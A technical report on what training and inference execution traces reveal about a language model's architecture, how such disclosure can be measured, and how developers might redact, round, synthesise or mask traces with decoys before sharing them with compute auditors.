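A model's configuration file lists the settings needed to build a copy without the trained weights, so it is a useful checklist for what a trace can reveal. The Mixtral 8×22B file on Hugging Face includes a width of 6,144, a feed-forward width of 16,384, 56 layers, 48 attention heads, 8 key/value heads, 8 experts with two used per token, and a vocabulary of 32,000. A full trace would reveal all of these through tensor shapes and counts.

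Some of the smaller settings in the file would probably appear in the trace too. One is the activation function, a simple formula applied inside the feed-forward part, which would have the same name in the trace if its operator were unfused. Another is a small constant, 0.00001, that prevents division by zero when the model rescales its intermediate results. It would appear if the software passed it to an operator. The file also lists the input and output tables as separate, which an auditor could check from the storage records, since a shared table would occupy a single block of memory.

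Other settings leave little evidence in a trace. The file sets a maximum context of 65,536 tokens, but a trace shows only the lengths used in the traced steps. The scale of the initial random weights is applied before the first step, so a trace from the middle of training would not contain it. The model encodes each token's position by rotating its queries and keys through angles that depend on a base number, which is 1,000,000 in this file. If the software calculated the angles in advance, the trace would contain only the shape of the resulting table.

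The table assumes a genuine trace with operator names, shapes and process groups, from every pipeline stage.

| Property | Recoverable? |
|---|---|
| Model width, feed-forward width, attention heads | Almost certainly |
| Number of layers and experts | Almost certainly |
| Vocabulary size | Almost certainly, apart from padding |
| Number formats, sequence length and tokens per step | Almost certainly, for the traced steps |
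| Parallelism layout | Almost certainly |
| Activation function and layer type | If fused kernels do not hide them |
| Learning-rate schedule | If the software records the rate and the auditor has enough steps |
| Total training tokens | If the auditor knows the number of steps of each kind |
| Maximum context length | If training used it in a traced step |
| Weights | No |
| Training text, its sources and its filtering | No |
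| Origin of the starting weights | No, unless the trace includes the loading of a named file |

The last row matters to an auditor who wants to know the total compute behind a model. According to *Beyond Task-Agnostic*, Qwen1.5-MoE's developers built it from an existing 1.8-billion-parameter model instead of training it from scratch, and reportedly needed about a quarter of the training resources of Qwen1.5-7B for comparable quality. In a trace, a step of that run would look the same whether the weights came from an earlier model or started as random numbers, so the auditor would have to ask about the earlier model and the compute used to train it.

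A trace reveals very little about the mix of training data. *Retrieval meets Long Context Large Language Models* reports that a 43-billion-parameter GPT model was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, 70 per cent of them English, from sources including Common Crawl, Wikipedia and Reddit. A trace of that run would show the number of tokens in each step but not their language or source. The model's large vocabulary might suggest that the developer expected several languages or a lot of code.

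If a trace included per-expert token counts, they could give a slightly better hint about the training data. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports that the choice of expert seems to follow syntax more than subject, especially in the first and last layers. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis* starts from the hypothesis that harmful prompts might change which experts the router selects. Even if they do, adding up the counts over thousands of mixed training sequences would blur the effect.

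### What the architecture is worth to a competitor

Developers have become more secretive about architecture. In 2020, OpenAI published the layer count, width, number of attention heads, batch size and learning rate of every GPT-3 model. According to *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), OpenAI stopped documenting its architectures in detail with GPT-3.5 in 2022. A trace from such a developer would disclose much of what the developer now withholds.

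A good architecture can save a lot of compute. *Mixtral of Experts* reports that Mixtral 8×7B outperforms Llama 2 70B while using 13 billion weights per token instead of 70 billion. *DeepSeekMoE* claims better performance than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with about 40 per cent of the computation. A rival that copied such an architecture and got a similar saving would need less than half as many chips for the same result.

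These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of architecture, because the models were also trained on different text. DeepSeekMoE's training data mixed Chinese and English, whereas about 90 per cent of Llama 2's was English. For Llama 3, Meta kept a standard design close to Llama 2's and credited the improvement mainly to better, more varied data and larger scale. If that is typical, a rival with the architecture but not the data would still lack the most valuable part.

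Many developers, including Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, also publish their architectures. Even the width and depth of NVIDIA's proprietary 43-billion-parameter model have been published. Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8×7B have the same width, depth and feed-forward width, which suggests that many of these numbers are conventional. A rival would learn little from seeing such numbers in a trace.

Information about a model's design is more valuable when the design is unusual. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models that combine attention with Mamba layers. Because Mamba layers process text in order, they give the model information about each token's position, so the attention layers do not need the usual rotation of queries and keys. The paper also reports that the mixture-of-experts version handles extensions to longer texts better than an earlier design without experts. If NVIDIA had not published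 the design, the operator names in a trace could have revealed both the Mamba layers and the missing rotation.

A trace would reveal that DeepSeek's researchers left experts out of the first layer, but not why. They had found that the load on that layer's experts took especially long to balance. A rival who worked out the 27-to-28 ratio could copy the decision without running that experiment, but would not know whether the same problem would arise in a different model. Copying would save a rival more when the choice had taken many expensive training runs to test. None of these papers measures that saving, so the commercial harm from disclosing an architecture remains a matter of judgement.

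A trace may give away valuable information even if the developer has published the model's architecture, because it also shows how the developer's engineers run the model efficiently. In *HAPMoE*, one model sends tokens to experts with AllGathers and the other with AllToAlls, and on the smallest clusters the larger model keeps part of its optimiser data in the host computer's memory. A detailed trace would show both choices, along with how long each operation took. A competitor with similar chips could use this to train its own models faster, whatever their architecture.

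## How can disclosure be measured before a trace is handed over?

A recipient of a full trace can read most of a model's dimensions directly. Once a developer has removed some of the fields, it is much harder to judge by eye what a recipient could still work out. To measure this, the developer can run a disclosure test, in which someone who does not know the model's design tries to recover it from the trace and the developer compares the result with the actual design. The developer can do this in private because it already has both the trace and the design.

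### Setting up the test

The test has five steps:

1. List the secrets. "The architecture" is too vague to score, so the list should name each property, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, and state how close an answer must be to count as a recovery.
2. Write down what the recipient already knows.
3. Produce the trace exactly as the recipient would get it.
4. Give it to people or programs that try to recover the secrets.
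5. Score their answers against the truth.

The recipient's existing knowledge can change the result a lot. An auditor may know the model's rough size from public statements, the type of chip from the cloud provider, and the design of the developer's earlier models from published papers. Many widths are conventional, so a good guesser would get some right without the trace. The tester should therefore run the attempt both with and without the trace. If guessers get the width right 30 per cent of the time from public information and 90 per cent with the trace, the trace accounts for the 60-point difference.

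The test should cover everything in the folder the auditor will receive, including the generated kernel code that PyTorch copies beside the trace. If the auditor will receive traces from several chips or several months, the test should use all of them together, because one trace can contain information missing from another.

A weak attempt to extract information makes any trace look safe, so the score is a minimum for what the trace discloses. If a method fails on all of 100 randomly chosen designs, that may be partly chance, and its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A better method might succeed far more often.

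### Three ways to score it

The simplest score is how often the recipient can identify which model on a known list produced a trace. If the list has 20 models and the recipient identifies 45 of 50 traces correctly, the accuracy is 90 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

For a model that is on no list, the tester can measure the error in each dimension. Take a model with the dimensions of Mixtral 8×22B, and suppose the recipient has never heard of it:

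| Property | Truth | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 56 | 60 | 7.1% |
| Width | 6,144 | 6,144 | 0 |
| Feed-forward width | 16,384 | 14,336 | 12.5% |
| Experts per layer | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Although the average error is 4.9 per cent, the recipient has two of the four secrets exactly. It is better to report the error for each property separately, especially when the developer cares much more about one of them. A small error can also be as bad for the developer as no error. If the recipient assumes that the width is a multiple of 128, any estimate within about 1 per cent of 6,144 rounds to the right answer.

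The third score is the number of plausible architectures that still fit the trace. Suppose a developer strips down a trace of the 43-billion-parameter GPT job until the recipient can learn only the total number of weights in the layers, 38.7 billion, to within 1 per cent. If the recipient assumes standard GPT layers, a width that is a multiple of 1,024, and between 20 and 150 layers, nine combinations of depth and width fit. If the trace also shows four equal pipeline stages, the number of layers must be a multiple of four, which leaves only 48 layers of width 8,192, the correct answer, and 124 layers of width 5,120. One more clue, such as the size of a single activation message and the number of tokens in it, would show which of the two is correct.

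This score depends on the recipient's assumptions. If the recipient considers widths in steps of 128 instead of 1,024, many more combinations fit. The tester also has to check that the true design is among those that remain, since the recipient would be misled by a short list that omits it. Two remaining designs offer little protection if the recipient can dismiss one as implausible, such as a 124-layer model of width 5,120.

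Success at identifying models from a known list can overstate how much a trace would reveal about a new design. A program that can only choose from a list will misidentify a new model as a listed one. Picking one model out of 60 also takes just under 6 bits of information, or six yes-or-no questions. Specifying a depth of up to 128 layers and a width in steps of 128 up to 16,384 takes 14 bits, without including anything about experts or attention heads. A trace could therefore contain enough information to pick out a listed model but too little to specify a new design.

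A list can also understate the danger, because a recipient who mistook Llama 3 8B for Mixtral 8×7B would score zero for the name but still have the right width, feed-forward width and depth. A list of models also omits the parallelism layout and the training recipe, which the developer may want to protect more than the architecture.

### InferNet: models from summary profiles

The most relevant evidence on known lists comes from *InferNet* (Anwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), which used aggregate GPU profiles. These contain much less than an execution trace. For each kernel, a profile gives the number of calls and the total, average, minimum and maximum running times, but not the order of the kernels or the dependencies between them. The profile also includes calls to the GPU's software and a few readings for the whole chip, such as clock speed, temperature and power.

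The researchers profiled 90 candidates, 60 in PyTorch and 30 in TensorFlow. These cover 66 different designs, since 24 appear in both frameworks. The researchers ran each candidate on two NVIDIA GPUs, a Tesla T4 and a Quadro RTX 8000, and collected 20 profiles per GPU, each covering ten inferences, for a total of 3,600 profiles.

The main test used the 60 PyTorch models. The researchers trained seven standard classifiers on three quarters of the profiles and tested them on the rest. The best one, a random forest, identified every model correctly, where guessing would have been right 1.7 per cent of the time. Three measurements, all running times of two kernels, gave almost the same accuracy. Most of the classifiers also needed only one profile per candidate.

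Accuracy fell when the training and test conditions differed:

| Test | Accuracy of the best classifier |
|---|---|
| Same models, GPU and framework | 100% |
| Final layer replaced | 100% |
| Half of the weights pruned | 100% |
| Trained on one GPU, tested on the other | 71–75% |
| Trained on one framework, tested on the other | 58–64% |
| Trained on both frameworks | 100% |

The pruning result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers pruned individual weights. This normally sets them to zero and leaves every matrix the same shape, so the chip runs much the same kernels as before. The cross-GPU figures may also overstate the method's accuracy, because they come from whichever classifier did best. The random forest had perfect accuracy in the main test but only 43 to 45 per cent when the GPU changed, and a real recipient would have to choose a classifier without knowing the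 correct answers. However, the last row shows that a recipient can recover the lost accuracy by collecting examples from both frameworks.

Anwar and colleagues also tested parts of the profile separately. Six of the seven classifiers reached 52 to 57 per cent accuracy using only a list of which kernels and events were present, with no times or counts. The random forest reached 61 per cent using only the readings for the whole chip. The researchers suspect that those readings partly reflect conditions during the test, but a developer can't assume that a field is harmless just because it contains no explicit reference to the model.

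The study tested finished models from public libraries, each making predictions on one GPU, and included no training runs. Most were image models, and only four of the 60 in the main test process text. Every model in the main test was on the list. A training profile would normally contain more kernels, because of the backward pass and the communication between chips, but these results don't show how much easier that would make identification.

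The paper's sample data suggest that a recipient would not always need a list. One sample covers ten inferences of RoBERTa, a text model with about 355 million weights. It contains 240 calls to one matrix-multiplication kernel and 720 to another, or 24 and 72 per inference. RoBERTa at that size has 24 layers, so each inference makes exactly one call per layer to the first kernel and three to the second. Someone who had never seen the model could make a good guess at its number of layers from these two counts in a summary.

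Older studies reached similar results from physical signals and shared hardware. Anwar and colleagues compare their work with six studies that also identified a model from a list, in their cases of 5 to 20 models, using electromagnetic emissions, cache timing, power use and similar measurements. Accuracy in those studies was at least 96.5 per cent. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which the magnetic field from a GPU's power cable revealed a model's structure. An auditor who receives only a file has no such measurements, so a disclosure test for traces does not need to include them.

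### Wave: which models fit the counters?

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses hardware counters for oversight. These are registers in the chip that count events such as arithmetic instructions and bytes loaded from memory. The paper's code and data, published as sept-usc's *Wave*, show how the method checks a claim about a model's size while the model is generating text. A program searches for an architecture that fits the counter readings but contradicts the claim, and the claim fails if the program finds one.

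If an operator claims that a model with 8 billion weights has at least 6 billion, the program looks for an architecture with fewer than 6 billion that would produce the same counters, and it should find none. If the operator claims at least 10 billion, the program should find a match below that size, because the real architecture is one. The repository sets up these two cases, with claims at 0.75 and 1.25 times the actual size, for variants of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on three types of NVIDIA GPU. A second set of tests checks claims about maximum size, where the operator tries to make a model look smaller by splitting its matrix multiplications into pieces.

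This is close to the third score, the number of architectures that still fit. An auditor who can rule out every model with fewer than 6 billion weights has learned something about the architecture, but much less than its exact dimensions. A disclosure test would also count the architectures that have not been ruled out. If thousands remained, the developer could let the auditor verify the model's size and still keep its design private.

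Rahman and Tajdari describe Wave differently, reporting that it identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy from 24 counters per kernel. But they cite the paper under another title, and the repository describes tests of size claims, not of identification. The range is therefore unconfirmed and not a sound basis for estimating what counters disclose. They also report that collecting the counters adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to running time, which would make a traced step 13 to 54 times as long. If that is right, it would be practical for a developer to collect counters for only a few steps.

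Unlike shapes, counters may also disclose whether a particular text was in the training set. *TRANSCOPE* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardware counters recorded while a finished model processes a text can indicate this. However, the study used a CPU, which exposes many more counters than a GPU does, and it counted a text as a member of the training set if it resembled the training data. An auditor with only a trace of training steps also could not choose texts to try. Even so, a developer that adds counters to a trace should add the training data to its list of secrets and test for it separately.

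### Measuring usefulness on the same trace

A disclosure test is only useful if someone also measures what the auditor can still do with the trace, because an empty file would get a perfect score. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both disclosure and usefulness for a different kind of trace, logs of the automated office workflows that companies give to AI agents. An engineer needs such a log to find out why a workflow failed, but the log may identify a customer.

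The researchers wrote three workflows with invented customers and planted faults in the workflows, such as selecting the wrong customer's records. They exported each log under 15 policies. For each export, a diagnostic program proposed a repair, and a second program applied it, ran the workflow again and checked the output. Separate programs tried to identify the customer from the same export. The main study covered 240 runs, 210 of them with faults. The table gives six of the policies.

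| Export | Correct output, of 210 faulty runs | Customer singled out, of 240 | Customer's identity exposed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Known patterns, such as e-mail addresses, blanked out | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Selected fields removed | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Counts and settings only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Results of comparisons, without the identities | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| A new pseudonym for each run | 210 | 0 | 0 |

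Blanking out patterns reduced the number of correct outputs by a third and still left the customer identifiable in most runs, often because the log contained the same address in an encoded form. A developer that removes fields from a training trace by intuition could likewise make the trace less useful and still reveal what it meant to hide.

The first row shows how a single score can mislead. The full log exposes the customer every time, yet it looks safer than the redacted one by the "singled out" score because it also exposes other customers, so the matching program often ended in a tie. A training trace could similarly look safer than it is if a recipient recovered every width but couldn't decide between two models that share them.

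Even with names removed, a recipient who already knew how many records each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs under each of the 15 policies. When the researchers removed seven counters from the export of comparison results, that attack stopped working and the diagnostic program still produced all 210 correct outputs. Operation counts in a training trace pose a similar risk, since they can reveal the number of layers even without any shapes. But an auditor may need those counts to calculate compute, so removing them could lose more useful information than removing the counters did here.

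Xu and colleagues also tested the exports with a second, independently written diagnostic program. On a separate set of 42 faulty runs, the program produced correct outputs for all 42 with pseudonyms but only 39 with comparison results. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept at most two losses, so the comparison results narrowly failed. Fixing the pass mark in advance matters just as much for a trace, because the developer and the auditor will want different ones. The test should also use the software the auditor will run.

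Another of their tests measured linkage, which is working out that two logs concern the same customer and input without knowing who the customer is. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In one workflow, linkage scored 0.96 using the pseudonyms and 0.66 using the comparison results, although neither revealed a name. For training traces, the equivalent would be telling that two runs used the same architecture, or that a developer had changed its design between audits. Developers may want to add this information to the list of secrets.

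The zeros in the table apply only to the matching programs the researchers tried. The researchers designed the pseudonyms for the same kinds of identifier that those programs search for, and all the customers and faults were artificial. The study's method transfers to training traces better than its numbers do.

For a training trace, usefulness could be the error in total compute, the share of parallelism layouts the auditor identifies correctly, and the share of planted falsehoods the auditor catches. Suppose a developer tests three versions of a trace:

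| Version | Error in compute | Model widths recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 90% |
| B | 3% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 20% |

Version C is worse than B for the auditor and no better for the developer, so neither side has a reason to choose it. Choosing between A and B involves a trade-off, which the two sides can negotiate using the numbers.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested a Chakra trace of a language model in training. Such an experiment would not need much compute, because shapes and counts do not depend on how well a model has learned. Researchers could build a model with random weights, train it for a few steps, record one of them, and move on to the next design. Recording 300 designs in three layouts each, with ten minutes on eight chips for every combination, would take 1,200 chip-hours, compared with the 30.84 million Meta used to train Llama 3 405B.

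Most of the designs should be new, but some should be published ones, for comparison with InferNet. They should vary in depth, width, attention heads and number of experts, and some should have widths that are not round numbers, to show how much a recipient relies on conventional sizes. The final test should use designs that were not used to develop the recovery programs. InferNet's main test used new profiles of the same 60 models, which is a much easier task. Some of the test designs should also run on a type of chip and in a layout that were not used to develop the programs.

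The recovery attempts should include at least three methods: the arithmetic that works on full traces, a program trained on examples, and a search for every architecture that fits the trace. A tool such as STAGE could supply as many examples as the program needs, and a real recipient could use it too. The researchers should repeat each attempt with different amounts of prior knowledge, from none to knowledge of the model's approximate size and the developer's previous designs.

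Every version of the trace, from complete to heavily reduced, would then get all three disclosure scores and the auditor's scores for compute, layout and planted falsehoods. These falsehoods could include a missing layer, an inflated duration and a wrong number format. Some of the test traces should be honest, because otherwise an auditor who rejects every trace would get a perfect score for detecting falsehoods.

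A public version of this experiment would also help with a conflict of interest. A developer that tests its own trace in private is the only one who sees the result, and it may prefer a high disclosure score because that justifies withholding more fields. Instead, both sides could agree on the recovery programs beforehand and try them on published architectures. The auditor could then ask the developer to run the same programs on its secret model, and a large difference between the two sets of scores would need an explanation.

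## What can be removed or disguised, and what does the auditor lose?

A developer whose trace fails a disclosure test can either remove or disguise information before sharing the trace, or keep it whole and control what the auditor sees and takes away. The table lists the main ways to change a trace, from lightest to heaviest, assuming the original was genuine.

| What the auditor gets | Total compute | Chip count | Layout | Feasibility of timing | Architecture disclosed |
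|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly all |
| No names or call stacks | Yes, if class labels remain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly all |
| Shapes rounded to powers of two | Roughly | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Depth, and some widths exactly |
| No timings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by replay | Nearly all |
| FLOP per operator class | Developer's figure only | Only if stated | No | Very roughly | Sometimes depth and width |
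| Communication only | Upper limit | Servers, perhaps not chips | Between servers | For the network | Often the width |
| Synthetic trace | No | No | No | No | Unmeasured |
| Real graph among decoys | Only with the developer's help | Only if stated | Hard to tell | No | Unmeasured for training traces |

### Names and call stacks

An operator's name can reveal an unreleased method, and a call stack (the list of functions that led to an operation) reveals how the developer organises its code. Removing both protects those details, but the tensor shapes still reveal the model's dimensions.

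If the developer hides operator names, the auditor loses little on ordinary matrix multiplications (GEMMs), because an operator that turns an m × k and a k × n matrix into an m × n matrix is probably a multiplication. Attention is a bigger problem if the developer also removes the operator's arguments, which include the causal setting. For Llama 3 405B, counting the full square of attention scores instead of the causal half raises the total FLOP count by about 4 per cent at a sequence length of 8,192 tokens and by 40 per cent at 131,072.

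The developer can avoid most of this loss by replacing each name with a class label, such as "GEMM" or "causal attention". Replacing is also better than deleting when the developer wants to hide a whole operation. If the developer deletes the node for an unpublished operator between two GEMMs, the second GEMM no longer appears to depend on the first, and a simulator might run them at the same time. An unlabelled stand-in keeps the order. *Surrogate Parenthood* (2011), a study of how to share sensitive graphs, found that replacing hidden connections with stand-ins protected the graph better than deleting them and left it more useful. Its tests used small standard patterns and artificial graphs, and did not cover hidden nodes.

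A recipient may still be able to infer what was removed. *An Analytical Survey of Provenance Sanitization* (2014), which reviews methods for redacting graphs that record how data was produced, warns that an attacker may be able to reconstruct the original graph from a redacted one, even if the redacted graph satisfies the policy. For example, a developer could remove every router from the trace of a mixture-of-experts model, but the AllToAll operations in each layer would still reveal that the model has experts.

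### Rounded shapes and timings

Rounding a model's dimensions may not disguise them, because developers tend to choose numbers that are already round. Llama 3 405B, for example, has a width of 16,384, a feed-forward width of 53,248, key and value matrices 1,024 wide and a vocabulary of 128,000. All four are multiples of 1,024, so rounding them to the nearest multiple of 1,024 would not change them.

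Rounding to the nearest power of two would change the feed-forward width to 65,536 and the vocabulary to 131,072. The other two numbers are already powers of two, so the trace would still contain the exact width of the model. The auditor's count of the matrix work would rise by 19 per cent, with almost all of the increase coming from the feed-forward part. The number of layers would stay the same, because rounding a shape does not change how often an operator runs.

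Random errors don't hide the model's dimensions either if the developer draws a new one for each operator. In the GPT-3 job described earlier, each chip runs every forward multiplication in a layer 3,072 times per step (96 layers × 32 sequences). If each copy has an independent 5 per cent error, the average is accurate to about 0.09 per cent, or about 11 on GPT-3's width of 12,288. A recipient who assumes the width is a multiple of 128 would recover it exactly. To prevent this, the developer would have to choose one error per dimension and use it everywhere, but the auditor's total would then have an error that more sampling would not remove.

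The developer also has to change every field that depends on the shape, including sizes in bytes, storage records, message sizes and any FLOP counts, because a recipient could work out the original shape from a field left unchanged.

Timings can be rounded with less loss if the steps are fine enough. The GEMMs in the GPT-3 job took about 0.1 milliseconds each on average. Rounding to the nearest millisecond would reduce most of these durations to zero, so the auditor could no longer check whether an operation ran faster than the chip allows. Rounding to the nearest 10 microseconds would change an average GEMM's duration by at most 5 per cent.

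Removing all timings from the trace hides how efficiently the developer runs the model and doesn't change the compute total. The auditor could replay the operations on the declared type of chip to get new durations, but these would not show how long the original run took or whether its chips also did other work.

### One total for each kind of operation

A developer could replace the graph with a short list of FLOP totals for GEMMs, attention and everything else. This list would disclose more than it seems to, and the auditor, unable to recalculate the totals, would have to trust the developer's arithmetic.

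Suppose the design of Llama 3 405B were secret, and its developer reported 2.42 × 10^12 FLOP per token for matrix work, 1.015 × 10^11 for attention, and a sequence length of 8,192. Over both passes, causal attention takes about:

attention FLOP per token = 6 × sequence length × width × layers

Dividing the attention figure by 6 × 8,192 gives about 2.065 million for width × layers. At 6 FLOP per weight, the matrix figure implies 403 billion weights. A standard layer has about 12 × width² weights, so the whole model has about 12 × width × (width × layers). Solving for the width gives about 16,300. The nearest multiple of 1,024 is 16,384, which implies 126 layers, and both the width and the layer count are correct.

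That result is partly luck, because a Llama 3 405B layer has almost exactly 12 × width² weights. The same method would put the width of Llama 3 8B at about 4,770 instead of 4,096. Even so, two totals and a sequence length are clearly not safe to share. A single combined total would prevent this calculation, but the auditor could not choose how to count attention. That would leave an uncertainty of up to 9 per cent for Llama 3 405B at 8,192 tokens.

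### Communication without the computation

A trace can also keep the messages and leave out the arithmetic. In *ATLAHS*, Shen, Jordan and colleagues (2025) present tools that do this for network simulation. They did not design the tools to protect secrets, and they published the original profiler reports alongside the reduced files.

ATLAHS uses NVIDIA's profiler to record the activity of each GPU. It keeps the communication operations and treats the time between them as computation. It then breaks each collective into individual sends and receives. It combines the GPUs in each server into one graph and replaces the messages between those GPUs with timed blocks, because the messages never reach the network. The resulting trace contains only sends, receives, and computations of a stated length.

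Network simulation remains accurate when the details of the computation are removed. Shen and colleagues report that simulated running times consistently differed from measured ones by less than 5 per cent. On the same AI jobs, ATLAHS was more accurate than ASTRA-sim in the two configurations that ASTRA-sim could run, although the ATLAHS files contained no details of the computation. ATLAHS does not record data dependencies between different GPU streams, which can distort how computation and communication overlap in the simulation. The largest AI jobs in the published collection used 256 GPUs.

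The reduced files can still reveal a model's width. In the 43-billion-parameter GPT job, suppose that each server holds eight chips and that the ranks follow the numbering described earlier. Every gradient exchange would then happen inside a server, so a timed block would replace the message that revealed the model's width of 8,192, but the messages between pipeline stages would remain. If one of those messages carried a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 16-bit numbers, its size would be 4,096 × 8,192 × 2 = 67,108,864 bytes. A recipient who knew the sequence length could divide that size by 4,096 and by 2 to get the width.

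The auditor, however, can no longer work out the total compute. A timed block can contain a matrix multiplication, a message inside the server or idle time, so its length gives only an upper limit on the compute, as with an unidentified kernel. If the blocks fill 90 per cent of a step and the chips average 40 per cent utilisation over the whole step, that limit is 2.25 times the real figure. A developer could hide computation for a second model in that gap. The auditor can still check whether the declared network could carry the traffic in the time available.

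Dropping the computation does not always make the files smaller. For one mixture-of-experts job on 256 GPUs, the profiler reports took up 21,581 MiB and the reduced files 31,902 MiB, probably in part because a single collective becomes many sends and receives. The reduced files were still consistently smaller than Chakra's.

### Synthetic traces

The synthetic trace generator that Sridharan and colleagues proposed in 2023 covers only communication. They first combined the traces of all ranks in a job into a "master trace", from which they could rebuild each rank's trace exactly. This kept the ranks consistent, so a replay would not fail because one rank was waiting for a message that no other rank would send.

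The researchers then fitted several small models to the patterns in Meta's production jobs. One selected the types of collective, by which the jobs fell into two main groups. Another drew message sizes from a Gaussian mixture, which is a combination of overlapping bell curves. The researchers also modelled the number of operations, the number of GPUs, how messages were split across the GPUs, and how message sizes and collective types depended on each other. The synthetic traces ran correctly on Meta's training cluster, and the paper describes their match with real message sizes as relatively good.

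Randomness alone does not guarantee that the generator obscures the production data. The paper argues that it naturally does, but reports no test of secrecy. Suppose the 43-billion-parameter GPT model accounted for many of the production traces. Its gradient messages would all be 9.0 GB, so one of the bell curves would be centred on that size. If samples from that curve varied by 1 per cent, the average of 100 would be accurate to about 0.1 per cent. Because message size grows with the square of the model's width, a recipient could calculate the width to within about 4 of the true 8,192.

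LayerDAG generates whole graphs, including computation. *LayerDAG* (Li, Shitole and colleagues, 2024) gives the risk of revealing a model's architecture as one reason companies cannot easily share real graphs. The method first sorts a graph's nodes into layers, which are not the layers of the AI model. The first layer contains every node that depends on no other, and each later layer contains the nodes whose dependencies are all in earlier layers.

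To create a new graph, LayerDAG adds one layer at a time. It predicts the number of nodes in the next layer, then uses diffusion to choose each node's type and connect the new nodes to those already in the graph. Diffusion starts with random values and corrects them over several rounds. Generation stops when LayerDAG predicts a layer with no nodes.

The researchers tested it on three collections of real graphs. TPU Tile contains pieces of machine-learning programs for Google's TPU chips, HLS contains C programs compiled for reconfigurable chips, and NA-Edge contains small neural networks that run on phones. For each collection, they trained one model on real graphs and another on synthetic ones to predict a quantity such as running time, then tested both on other real graphs. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the true values.

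| Collection | Graphs | Average nodes | Largest graph | Correlation after training on real graphs | After training on LayerDAG graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU Tile | 6,301 | 41 | 394 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| HLS | 2,062 | 89 | 356 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| NA-Edge | 2,000 | 231 | 339 | 0.996 | 0.990 |

LayerDAG had the highest correlation of all the generators compared, but correlation makes the synthetic graphs look better than they are. On NA-Edge, the two correlations are almost equal, but the average error of the predictions rose from 0.3 to 0.9. In a separate test on artificial graphs with strict rules about which nodes could connect, only 56 per cent of LayerDAG's graphs followed the rules, compared with 37 per cent for the best competing generator.

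All of these graphs are far smaller than a training trace. The GPT-3 job has about 187,000 operations per GPU, roughly 475 times as many as the largest graph in the three collections. The published version also handles only categories, such as operator type, while a useful training trace would need numbers for sizes and durations. The researchers leave such continuous values to an extension.

The LayerDAG experiments test whether the graphs obey logical rules, whether they predict performance, whether the method works for performance levels outside its training data, and how to balance speed against quality. They do not test secrecy, so neither LayerDAG nor the 2023 generator comes with evidence that a recipient could not recover the original design. A developer would have to test whether the generator's output discloses its designs, looking especially for near-copies of its own models. A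 company with only a few large models is at particular risk because its generator would have few examples to combine.

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of standard tests for AI infrastructure, distinguishes systems that use a trace as a workload from those that use it as evidence about the original run. An auditor cannot use a synthetic trace as evidence, even though a hardware vendor can use it as a workload.

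Synthetic traces produced by a generator cannot be linked to any particular run. If one developer trained a model for 20,000 steps and another trained the same model for a million, generators trained on their traces would produce nearly identical output. An undeclared model that accounted for 1 per cent of the production traces would influence about 1 per cent of the synthetic ones, and nothing would identify it as a separate run. Auditors could still use synthetic traces to develop and test software before running it on real ones.

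### Decoys and disguised runs

A developer can also share the real graph but hide it among false ones. *Proteus*, a 2024 conference paper by Gao, Haghifam and colleagues, presents this approach for companies that want an outside specialist to make a model run faster without learning its architecture.

Proteus cuts the model's graph into pieces of similar size, typically 8 to 16 operators, and creates decoys for each real piece. One program generates connection patterns that resemble those of real models, and another assigns operators to them so that the inputs and outputs fit. The specialist optimises every piece without knowing which are real. The owner then picks out the real pieces and rejoins them.

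If Proteus cuts a model into n pieces and adds k decoys to each, there are (k + 1)^n possible models. Ten pieces with 20 decoys each give about 1.7 × 10^13 combinations. Gao and colleagues report that a program trained to spot decoys still left between 10^7 and 10^32 possible models. The cuts prevented some optimisations, so in tests the finished models ran on average 8 per cent slower than they would have without protection with one optimiser, and 2 per cent slower with another. The specialist also has to process k + 1 times as many pieces.

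The tests covered image models and small language models such as BERT. A large language model would be harder to hide, because it repeats the same layer many times. If each copy of a real piece came with different decoys, a recipient could look for the piece that appeared in every group. The developer could reuse the same decoys for each copy, but then a recipient who identified one copy would have identified them all. The number of combinations would also be much smaller than the formula suggests.

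Decoys are much less suitable for an auditor than for an optimiser. In the ten-piece example, the auditor would receive 210 pieces, only ten of them real. Adding up the FLOP for all of them could give about 21 times the true total, so the developer would have to say which pieces to count. If the FLOP counts in each group varied by 10 per cent either way, a dishonest developer could pick the smallest piece in every group and understate the total by about 10 per cent.

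*The Case for the Anonymization of Offloaded Computation* (2023) proposes a related disguise, mixing the steps of several programs running on a system at the same time. An auditor could still add up the whole system's compute but would struggle to tell how much of it went to any one training run.

*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) changes the run instead of the record, to stop attackers from inferring a model's architecture from its running times and memory use. It splits layers, widens them, adds zeros to results and inserts extra layers that leave the output unchanged. This made ResNet-18, an 18-layer image model, look 44 layer edits away from its real design while running only 2 per cent slower. In another test, an attacker would have read a layer with 64 inputs and 128 outputs as having 207 inputs and 93 outputs.

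An execution trace of the altered run would give the auditor the correct total for the work the chips did. But that total would include work the model did not need, which the auditor could not easily separate from the rest. The disguise might also fail, because a trace lists additions of zero and duplicated layers in more detail than the attackers in the study could see.

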